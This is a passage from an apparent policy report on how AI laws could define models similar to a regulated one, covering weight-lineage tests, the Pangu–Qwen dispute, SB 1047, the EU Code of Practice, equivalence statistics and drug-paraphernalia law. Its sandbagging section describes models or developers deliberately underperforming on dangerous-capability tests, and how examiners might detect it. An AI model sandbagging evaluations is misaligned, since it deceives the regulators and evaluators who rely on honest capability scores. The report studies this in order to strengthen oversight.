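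But building and training two models the same way does not produce similar weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, dataset and algorithm, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They tested the two models at four points, from 100 million to 18 billion tokens of training, and found no significant sign of a connection between them.

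Matching weights are strong evidence that two models share a history, because developers who independently follow the same training recipe produce weights that look unrelated. This differs from chemistry, where identical structures don't show that one laboratory copied another, since any laboratory that follows the same synthesis produces the same molecule.

A shared training method leaves faint traces in models' weights. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared pairs of models by how the overall size of their weights changes from layer to layer. The average similarity was 0.31 for 27 pairs of unrelated models and 0.65 for 10 pairs from the same series, which share a training method but differ in size. The 20 pairs with a common base model all scored at least 0.997. The measure separates models with a common base from the rest very well, but scores for unrelated and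 same-series pairs overlap too much for a court to infer a shared training method from one score.

### Tests for a common origin

Zhu and colleagues developed a statistical test of whether two models started from separate random weights. It has four steps:

1. Assume that they did. The order of the hidden units in one model then has nothing to do with the order in the other.
2. Match each hidden unit in the first model to the most similar one in the second.
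3. Check whether the matched units occupy the same positions, with unit 1 matching unit 1, unit 2 matching unit 2, and so on.
4. Calculate the probability of agreement at least this close if the assumption is true. This probability is called the p-value.

The 21 Llama-type models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The test identified all 69, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. For unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread between 0 and 1, as they should be. One of the fine-tunes, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's original training budget. The test still clearly showed its origin, even though the European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider once the further training reaches one-third of the original.

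Such small p-values matter when a regulator has many models to check. Bin Adil and Aamir count 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face and cite a survey in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent model. If a regulator compared one covered model with 2.9 million unrelated ones and treated any p-value below 1% as a match, it would wrongly flag about 29,000 of them. With a cut-off of one in a billion, it would expect to flag none.

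Bin Adil and Aamir tested their own tool on 15 models whose publishers had documented their origins, comparing each with 8 possible parents. It identified all 13 true pairs and falsely matched none of the other 107. However, zero errors in 107 trials is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, which would be far too high for a search of the whole site. They consider a false match the tool's worst error, so they designed it to give no verdict in doubtful cases.

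An older method, HuRef, relies on the finding that fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a base model's weight vectors. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the 20 pairs of models with a common base scored 0.996 or more on HuRef, and 26 of the 27 unrelated pairs scored between −0.1 and 0.1. The other unrelated pair, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's 7B model, scored 0.38. HuRef could not compare models with different numbers of layers.

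All these tests are better at establishing a connection than at ruling one out. Zhu and colleagues' probabilities are exact only if their assumptions about how developers train models hold and nobody has rearranged the weights afterwards. Their second test, for disguised models and different architectures, still found the connection after they had retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into Llama 3.2 3B. But they estimated its error rate from experiments and did not prove it. Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that their tool can catch everyone who tries to evade it. A regulator would also need some assurance that the weights a company submits are the ones it uses.

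A match also doesn't show which model, if either, was made from the other. Suppose R's developer had published an early version of R, before its training passed the legal threshold, and a university had fine-tuned that version. The university's model would match R even though nobody made it from R. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot tell a parent from a sibling. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) suggests that earlier methods also confuse members of a family with direct descendants. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer which model was made from which, using the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its fine-tuning data. Publication dates and training records may be simpler evidence in court.

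### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A public accusation in July 2025 shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its many parallel blocks for each piece of text. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B by "upcycling", or turning an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

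The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, rather than the individual weights. Each layer of a transformer has four "attention" matrices, called query, key, value and output, which the model uses to relate each word to others in the text. The group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, layer by layer, which gave four curves for each model. They then rescaled the curves and correlated each with its counterpart in the other model. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. They wrote that most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and that even closely related ones rarely exceeded 0.8.

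Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained available.

The accusers also pointed out a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice suggests that Huawei's engineers reused some of Qwen's code. But code can specify a model's architecture without containing any weights, so the notice is weak evidence that Huawei started from Qwen's weights.

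Pangu's score of 0.927 is strong evidence of a relationship only if unrelated models score much lower. Chen and colleagues later applied the same type of measure to their 27 pairs of unrelated models, and 15 pairs scored above 0.7. Five scored above 0.927, and the highest score was 0.956, for Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's 7B model. A cut-off at Pangu's score would therefore have wrongly classed 19% of these pairs as related. That percentage is rough because the pairs come from only eight models, but HonestAGI's baseline was clearly too low. Two sizes of Llama 2 that do not share a base model scored even higher, at 0.984.

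The measure probably produces high scores so easily because it reduces billions of weights to a few short curves, with one point per layer. Any two curves that rise steadily from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly, whatever the models' origins. A comparison of half a million individual weights is far less likely to produce a high score by coincidence.

This weakens HonestAGI's case without clearing Huawei. The known fine-tunes in Chen and colleagues' comparison all scored at least 0.997 on this measure, well above Pangu, but Huawei was accused of making a much more drastic change than fine-tuning. Huawei's technical report claimed 13 trillion tokens of training, which could have lowered the score if the training had started from Qwen's weights. Because both companies had published their models, a test like Zhu and colleagues' could have provided much better evidence. *Model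 Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test based on models' outputs and uses unrelated control models to establish how much similarity to expect by coincidence. Any test used to enforce a law should do the same before anyone looks at the accused model's score.

In the AET case, the chemists disagreed about which features of a molecule mattered. The models in the Pangu dispute could be measured exactly, and the main uncertainty was how similar unrelated models normally are, which researchers can find out by testing more models.

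### How close is substantially similar?

Even with perfect measurement, a law that required "substantially similar" weights would have to specify how to measure similarity. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with its "Thinking" version, which has the same base but different further training. Four measures gave scores of at least 0.998. A fifth, which focuses on the directions in which the weights moved most, gave 0.184. All five results are correct, just as AET and DMT have the same number of each kind of atom but belong to different classes of amine.

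The fifth measure helps estimate how much further training a model has had. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of an instruction dataset, the score was 0.976, and with the whole dataset it fell to 0.889. But, as with shares of compute, a larger change isn't necessarily more dangerous.

The measures best at detecting a common origin are even less informative about what fine-tuning did. Chen and colleagues' 20 pairs with a common base included models fine-tuned for conversation, mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, and HuRef scored all 20 pairs between 0.996 and 1. HuRef is useful for tracing descent because ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the score, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish B, with its extra training in virology, from a version of R fine-tuned to translate medical records.

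### What a structural test would do with C and D

The table compares C and D with R, and adds B and E.

| Model | R's architecture? | Weights match R's? | Made from R? | Performs about as well as R? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: fine-tune of R | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| C: independent, weak | Yes | No | No | No |
| D: distilled from R | No | No | Yes, through R's answers | Yes |
| E: independent rival | Not necessarily | No | No | Yes |

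If the aim is to find models as capable as R, a test of architecture gets both C and D wrong. It would restrict C, whose developer only used a published design, and exempt D. A test of weights correctly excludes C, but it also excludes D, because D's developer started from new random weights and copied only R's answers. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count distilled models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that distillation can't be detected by examining weights.

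CKA can at least compare R with D, because it does not require matching architectures. D might score fairly high if training on R's answers had given it similar internal representations. But E might also score high if its developer had used similar data. Neither score would show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

For a model like B, a match is still some evidence of danger. If a regulator knows that R can do something harmful, it has good reason to suspect that a model with nearly the same weights can do it too. Fine-tuned models also inherit weaknesses from their base models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites evidence that adversarial prompts developed against a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts developed against unrelated models. But fine-tuning can remove an ability or add a safeguard, so the regulator would have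 to test B itself.

Chemists have some basis for predicting how a structural change will alter a drug's effect, but the weight measures described here only measure how similar two models are and can't be used to predict what either can do. An AI law that followed the Analogue Act and required both similar weights and similar behaviour would exempt D and E, however dangerous they were.

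## Similarity of capability and behaviour

Tests of descent and tests of weights both miss model E, the independent rival that matches R in capability. To cover E, a law has to compare what E and R can do.

### Scores, dangerous abilities and answers

Developers publish test scores for most new models, so it is easy to check whether two models have similar scores. But a score is only the share of questions a model answers correctly, and it doesn't show which ones. If R gets 82% of the questions right and another model gets 80%, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong could be anywhere from 62% to 98%.

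Two models have equally dangerous capabilities if they would give someone about the same help in causing a specified harm. An early text of SB 1047, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), called the ability to give such help a "hazardous capability", but only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an uncovered rival gave the same help as a covered model, the covered model's developer could have argued that its model no longer had a hazardous capability. This is one reason for a law to cover close rivals too.

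Two models give similar answers if they respond to individual questions in the same way, including making the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can show that one model learned from the other, but they are poor evidence of danger because two harmless models can share them.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, similarly distinguish two direct measures of change in a modified model. One compares capability profiles and the other compares answers to individual questions. They set no threshold for either because they think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They consider the choice of threshold a legal and policy decision.

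### California's performance clause

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The bill based this comparison on the benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models.

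*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the second criterion was an attempt to "future-proof" the bill. As training methods improved, it would have acted as a compute threshold that fell every year. The table uses a threefold reduction each year, the slow end of Barnett's range, and the earlier price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP.

| Year of training | Compute needed for the 2024 level (FLOP) | Cost |
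|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2025 | 3.3×10^25 | $33 million |
| 2026 | 1.1×10^25 | $11 million |
| 2027 | 3.7×10^24 | $3.7 million |
| 2028 | 1.2×10^24 | $1.2 million |

The words "in 2024" keep the benchmark fixed. Without them, it would be whatever a developer could achieve with 10^26 FLOP at the time, which rises as methods improve. Such a phrase is easy to misplace. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March text also kept "in 2024" in the plain compute criterion by mistake, and the bill's author agreed to remove it.

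The clause depended on the performance expected from a quantity of compute rather than on a model's actual performance, so developers could apply it before training. But they could not look up the scores of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, because the institute reports that the most capable models of the time had used no more than 5×10^25 FLOP. Even if several such models had existed, their scores would have varied with the quality of their data and methods, and the clause did not specify whether a new model had to match the best of them or the worst.

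According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics worried that the clause would gradually extend the law to smaller models. The table suggests they were right about the direction. Whether this was a defect depends on the law's aim. If the aim is to prevent mass casualties, the extension is useful, because a model that matches the largest 2024 models and can help someone cause such harm can still do so in 2028, when it is cheap and many more people can make one. If the aim is to watch the few developers entering unknown territory, a model at the 2024 level is of little interest by 2028.

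The legislature sided with the critics. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, describes a definition with no performance clause and a new cost floor of $100 million. Both changes could only narrow the law, because one removed an alternative to the compute threshold and the other added a condition. E, which cost about $50 million at the price above, fell outside the new definition on both compute and cost.

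### The European standard moves with the frontier

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators must use appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this standard, but a model trained with less can still meet it.

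The European Commission can also designate a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to this standard. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for that decision:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations of capability;
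- the model's reach in the European market, including its business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth directly measures what a model can do. The last two concern its commercial success, so the Commission could designate a popular model that performs less well than the leading models.

California's clause compared every new model with the 2024 level of capability, whereas the European definition compares it with the most advanced models at the time. Suppose E matches R when R is among the most advanced models, but two years later other models are far ahead of both. E no longer matches the most advanced models, although its capabilities have not changed. The compute-based presumption would still apply to E, because its developer used 5×10^25 FLOP, but a model below 10^25 FLOP could drop out of the category.

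Each baseline also has a practical weakness. A fixed baseline depends on old tests, which stop being useful once most new models score near 100% or developers have trained on the questions. A moving baseline depends on companies' disclosures. If a company keeps its best model private, its rivals cannot know whether their own models match it, although the word "recorded" suggests that only documented capabilities count.

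Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act avoids the choice by defining an effect without comparing it to that of a reference drug. An AI law could similarly define a forbidden ability in absolute terms, but that definition would not be a test of similarity.

### Similarity as a reason for lighter duties

The most detailed official test of similarity between AI models is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the European Union published in July 2025. The Code sets out voluntary commitments through which developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and it uses the similarity test to reduce a developer's duties. Appendix 2 lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a *safe reference model*. The comparison is made one risk at a time, so a model could qualify on the risk of cyberattacks but not on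 the risk of biological weapons.

There are three tests:

1. The developer has looked for ways in which the new model could cause the harm and foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference model.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks are all lower than the reference model's or equal to them, within a negligible margin of error. Small increases do not matter if they do not materially increase the risk.
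3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it does not know about the reference model. If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk.

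The second test sets only an upper limit on the new model's abilities, so a much weaker model passes easily. The effect limb of the Analogue Act sets a lower limit instead, so an unlisted drug qualifies if it is at least as strong as the listed one. The tests differ because the second grants an exemption and the Act imposes a restriction, and only a restriction should extend to stronger products.

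The developer's interest in showing similarity is also reversed. Under a law that restricts models similar to R, E's developer would try to show that E is different or weaker. Under the Code, a developer benefits from showing that its model is similar to an accepted one or weaker. Low capability scores help the developer in both cases, so a regulator has reason to check that they are genuine.

SB 1047 contained an exemption of the same type before the Assembly removed it. The April text let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if the planned model would score lower than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks and would not have greater general capability. The comparison model could be a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or another exempt model.

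Without a margin of error, a new model could fail a requirement to score lower on *all* benchmarks even if it were no more capable than the model it is compared with. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on ten benchmarks, and luck decides which one scores higher on each. If the benchmarks are independent and there are no ties, the chance that the new model scores lower on all ten is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. The Code prevents this problem by allowing a margin of error, but does not specify how large a "negligible" margin may be.

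### Drift through chains of comparison

Two models can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Suppose a law covers every model that scores within 5 points of a covered model, including models covered only by this rule. If a covered model R scores 82%, a model at 77% is also covered. A model at 72% is then covered because it is within 5 points of the one at 77%, and after six steps the law covers a model at 52%, which is too far below R to be called similar.

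Drug law has a real chain of this kind, from DMT to AET to AMT, but the DEA listed AET through a separate procedure before prosecutors used it as a reference.

If a rule relieves developers of duties when a new model is similar to the previous one, a chain of similar models can lead to more dangerous ones. For example, if each new version may score 2 points higher than the previous one without a full assessment, the tenth new version may score 20 points higher than the only model that received one.

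SB 1047's exemption allowed chains of models, but measured performance could only fall along a chain because each model had to score lower than the previous one on every relevant benchmark. The danger was that models could improve at things general benchmarks do not measure. For example, a developer could have made a series of models, each slightly worse at general tasks than the last but with more knowledge of virology.

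Samwald and colleagues limit drift by restricting which models can serve as the reference. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment, with the risk found acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. A model that relied on similarity to skip part of the assessment has not completed it, so on the natural reading it cannot be the reference for a third model. Every comparison is then made directly with a fully assessed model or with one that predates the Code.

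Comparison with older models is the weak point, because nobody was required to assess them under the Code. But a model cannot serve as a reference if there are other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable, which excludes an old model with a known problem.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models and for any model where the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A developer therefore cannot usually rely on a rival's secret model just because the two models score similarly. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

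### When two scores count as equal

Suppose an examiner gives R 500 questions and D another 500 of the same kind. R gets 82% right and D gets 80%, so D's score is 2 points lower. Part of that difference may be luck, because another set of questions would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) ≈ 0.0248,

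or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, giving −2 ± 4.9 points. The method behind such an interval captures the true difference in 95% of repeated tests. Since this interval includes zero, the test has not shown any difference between the models.

Finding no significant difference between D and R doesn't show that they are equal. If they had scored the same percentages on only 50 questions each, the interval would be −2 ± 15.4 points, and the test would again find no significant difference, even though D could be far worse than R. If a law treated "no significant difference" as proof of similarity, a short, poor test would establish similarity more easily than a long, careful one.

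Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof: the examiner first decides how large a difference would still be unimportant, say 5 points in either direction, and then has to rule out anything larger. The usual method checks whether a 90% confidence interval falls entirely within those limits, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests with a 5% error rate each. For R and D, the interval runs from about −6.1 to +2.1 points. It includes 0 and extends below −5, so the examiner has shown neither a difference nor equality within 5 points. With the same percentages, showing equality would have required about 925 questions for each model.

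There is a cheaper way to get a clear answer, which is to give both models the same questions and keep the individual results. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | D right | D wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R right | 380 | 30 | 410 |
| R wrong | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The scores are still 82% and 80%, but the models now differ on only 50 questions. Difficult questions no longer add to the uncertainty, because both models faced them. The standard error falls to

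√(30 + 20 − (30 − 20)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.0141,

or 1.4 points, and the 90% interval becomes about −4.3 to +0.3. It lies entirely within 5 points of zero, so the examiner *has* now established equality by that standard. Two laboratories that exchanged only their total scores could not have done this.

For a one-sided rule like the Code's, only the upper end of the range matters. D could plausibly be 2.1 points better than R with separate questions, but only 0.3 points better with shared questions. The developer would still have to explain why that difference is negligible for the risk in question, because no formula sets the margin. A five-point difference may mean nothing on a school mathematics test, but on a test of planning a biological attack it may be the difference between failing at one critical step and completing it.

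### Agreement in right and wrong answers

The same table shows how alike the models' answers are. R and D are right or wrong together on 450 of the 500 questions, or 90%. This sounds like a close match, but two unrelated models with these scores would often agree too, because both are usually right. If their successes were independent, they would agree on

0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.692,

or about 69% of the questions. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts this chance level and divides by the most that agreement could exceed it:

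κ = (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.68.

Kappa is 0 if two models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, becomes unstable when models make few mistakes. Two models that each get 98% right would agree on about 96% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 98%, kappa is only 0.49, and on a 500-question test that value depends on just ten mistakes by each model. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer a model gives. When two models both get a question with three wrong options wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they erred at random. Matching more often than that is stronger evidence of similarity than both models getting the same questions wrong.

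In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called CAPA that addresses both problems. It uses the probability each model gives to each option and adjusts for the agreement that follows from high accuracy alone. They found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models. In one leaderboard dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but large and accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

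A kappa of 0.68 is therefore not enough to show that D learned from R. Capable models may share mistakes because they learned from much the same public text, or because the answer key is wrong. As in the Pangu dispute, the examiner needs a baseline from unrelated models of similar ability. A score of 0.68 is unremarkable if unrelated pairs typically score 0.6, but strong evidence of a connection if they rarely exceed 0.3.

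### Tracing a model from what it writes

Free text contains more clues to which model wrote it than multiple-choice answers do. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun, Yida Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a passage. It was right 97.1% of the time on passages it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal was in the models' choice of words, but a classifier could still tell the models apart after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text.

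This problem is easier than the one a regulator would face. One of five models had written each passage, and the classifier had examples from all five. A regulator would want to know whether D had learned from R, from some other model, or from none. D could also resemble R because both learned from public web pages that contain R's answers.

The output-based test from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* is closer to the legal question. It gives the same prompts to the suspected derivative, its possible parent and unrelated control models, then checks whether the suspected derivative's outputs match the parent's more often than the controls'. In trials on more than 600 models, it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct.

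As with weight-based tests, a wide search produces many false matches. If only 10 of 1,000 models descend from R, a test that detects 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 8 or 9 derivatives and about 20 other models. A match can justify a request for training records, but it should not decide a case by itself.

The models in those trials were also mostly small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and most derivatives were built from their parents' weights. A distilled model like D may have learned from several teachers, which could make it harder to detect. But an outsider looking for evidence of its origin can examine only its outputs.

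### One model with two scores

All these calculations assume that a model has a single score on a given test, but the score can vary widely with the setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

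The setups used different *harnesses*, the software that passes a test to the model and returns its replies. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI designed both of these features for its own models.

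The amount of reasoning the examiner allowed also mattered, but mostly in the Standard harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, which are 37 points apart, come from different effort levels. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. Across the table, Astra's score ranges from 17.5% to 99.9%, so under a rule that defined similarity as a difference of less than 5 points, Astra in one setup would not be similar to Astra in another.

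Comparing scores from different setups can easily mislead people. Many reports, including an earlier one from TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. Astra still leads by a wide margin with the Standard harness, at 62.7%, but much of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

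ARC Prize now publishes results from both a common harness and harnesses built for particular models, because the common harness is the fairest way to compare two models under identical conditions, while a harness built for the model gives a better idea of what its users can achieve. A law would have to choose between them. If its purpose is to prevent harm, results from the model's own harness are more relevant, since someone who wants to misuse a model will not restrict themselves to a neutral test setup. But testers would then have to make an equally serious effort to bring out the abilities of R and the other model, and a regulator would have to judge whether the efforts were equal when the methods were different.

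### Abilities that a test fails to reveal

*Under-elicitation* means that a test reveals less than a model can do. It can happen without bad intent, for example when evaluators choose poor instructions, withhold useful tools or stop too early. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled the model's score. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. This is a developer's account of its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make the general effect credible.

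Under-elicitation can make different models look alike. If a poor setup limits both R and a stronger model to scores of 20%, an examiner may conclude that they are equally capable. Under-elicitation can also hide similarity if R's developer has spent months finding the best setup for R while an outside examiner has one afternoon to test D.

Legal definitions can require evaluators to look for hidden abilities, such as knowledge that a model has but refuses to share. In SB 1047's April text, a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. President Biden's rescinded order similarly covered models that people could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks, even if the supplier had added safeguards.

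The Code has the most specific requirements. For a full assessment, evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also match the tools and software customers will use with the model. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most risks. This is expensive. A developer who relies on similarity can use lighter benchmarks instead, but they make it harder to notice when the new model's scores understate its abilities.

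*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance. A developer could train a model to fail questions about a restricted subject, or a model could itself perform worse when its inputs resemble a test. Developers have an obvious incentive to sandbag if a low score keeps a product outside the law. The Code requires evaluators to use methods that reduce this risk, and mentions fine-tuning as one way to bring out abilities.

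Crude sandbagging can be detected statistically. A model that guesses at random should get about 50 of 200 four-option questions right. If it gets only 20, it is probably identifying the correct answers and avoiding them. A model could also imitate random guessing or fail only the hardest questions, and an examiner could not detect this from the score alone. The examiner could compare the model's results on related subjects, fine-tune it and test it again, or inspect its training records. None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden ability, so a finding that it is *not* similar to R is usually less secure than a finding that it is.

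### The tests applied to D and E

D and E are each similar to R under some tests but not others. The table's entries for the Californian clause are based on an assumed threefold yearly improvement in training methods.

| Test | D: distilled from R | E: independent rival |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's performance clause | Enough compute if trained in 2026 or later | Enough compute if trained in 2025 or later |
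| EU capability standard | Met while R is among the leaders and D matches it; presumed in any case above 10^25 FLOP | Same |
| Equality within 5 points | Shown by the paired test above | Likely, but needs its own test |
| Equal dangerous abilities | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shared mistakes and style | Probably more than between unrelated models | Probably no more than between unrelated models |
| R as a safe reference under the Code | Only if D's maker has enough information about R | Same, which is unlikely between rivals |

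The Californian clause does not clearly cover D. The clause depends on what a *quantity of compute* could be expected to achieve, but D performs well because its maker trained it on R's answers. A developer could argue that 2×10^25 FLOP was too little for ordinary training in 2025, even though it was enough for distillation. A prosecutor would reply that a reasonable expectation should account for the developer's chosen method. The clause did not settle this, so a definition meant to include distilled models should refer to the performance expected from the whole training plan.

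Shared mistakes could connect D to R, but they would not show that D is dangerous. R may have refused harmful requests while producing D's training data, which would then contain many refusals and little harmful knowledge. D could also have lost R's safeguards while keeping general abilities that make a harmful task easier. Its score of 80% on general questions is consistent with both cases.

The same problem arises with E, which shares no history with R. E could match R in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, yet be much more capable in virology because its developer chose different training data. Even if a regulator found that the two models had equal scores and unrelated mistakes, it would still have to test E for the specific ability that justified restricting R.

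## How existing law decides what a thing is designed for

Tests of descent and similarity compare one product with another. A purpose test needs no reference product, because it asks what a thing is for. That can depend on any of four things:

- the maker's state of mind, or the use the maker had in view;
- the thing's physical or technical features, and the use they suit;
- its marketing, or the use for which sellers display and advertise it;
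- its actual use, or what most buyers do with it.

Suppose a kitchenware company makes a metal spoon for measuring saffron. The bowl holds a tenth of a cubic centimetre, a size that suits saffron and cocaine equally well. One shop displays the spoons beside a book about cocaine. Nationally, 60% of buyers use the spoons for spices and the rest use them for drugs.

A spoon is a kitchen spoon if the test is its maker's intention or how most buyers use it. Its features do not settle the question. If the test is marketing, spoons in a shop that markets them for drug use are drug equipment, while identical spoons in the supermarket next door are not. If the share of buyers who use the spoons for drugs later rises to 60%, they will become drug equipment under the majority-use test, although nobody has altered them.

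### Drug paraphernalia

In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began requiring a $150 licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Licensed shops had to record their buyers' names and addresses for the police. A shop called The Flipside, which sold records and jewellery as well as pipes, sued before the village had enforced the law against it. A federal appeals court agreed that the wording was too vague, partly because it could not tell whether "designed" referred to the retailer's intent or the manufacturer's, or whether an item had to be suited only to drug use.

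In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), the Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that "designed for use" covers at least an item "principally used with illegal drugs by virtue of its objective features", meaning features the manufacturer designed. The intentions of the retailer and the customer are irrelevant. The drug use has to result from the way the manufacturer made the item, so it is not enough that many people use it with drugs. The police chief had testified that he had never seen anyone use a roach clip for anything except holding the end of a cannabis cigarette. Ordinary pipes were outside the definition because people mainly used them for purposes other than taking illegal drugs.

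Goods are "marketed for use" only if the retailer deliberately displays them in a way that appeals to or encourages illegal drug use. The Flipside had put *High Times* magazine and a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine* close to pipes and coloured rolling papers. A sign in the same part of the shop said that buyers of "head supplies" had to be 18, "head" being slang for a frequent drug user.

The justices found the marketing test clearer than the design test, and thought it less likely to lead to discriminatory enforcement than examining items one by one. Their ruling on vagueness was limited because the shop had attacked the law on its face, which required showing that the wording was too vague in every application. The shop failed because the wording plainly covered roach clips. The Court acknowledged that village officials, including the attorney who drafted the law, had given confused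 testimony about other items.

Congress banned interstate trade in drug paraphernalia in 1986. The current provision, the U.S. Code's *Drug paraphernalia*, covers equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" in making, hiding or taking illegal drugs. It gives fifteen examples, from water pipes to cocaine freebase kits, and lists eight kinds of evidence a court may consider:

- instructions supplied with the item;
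- descriptive materials that explain or depict its use;
- advertising;
- the way the seller displays it;
- whether the seller is a legitimate supplier of such goods, such as a licensed tobacco dealer;
- the item's share of the business's total sales;
- its legitimate uses in the community;
- expert testimony about its use.

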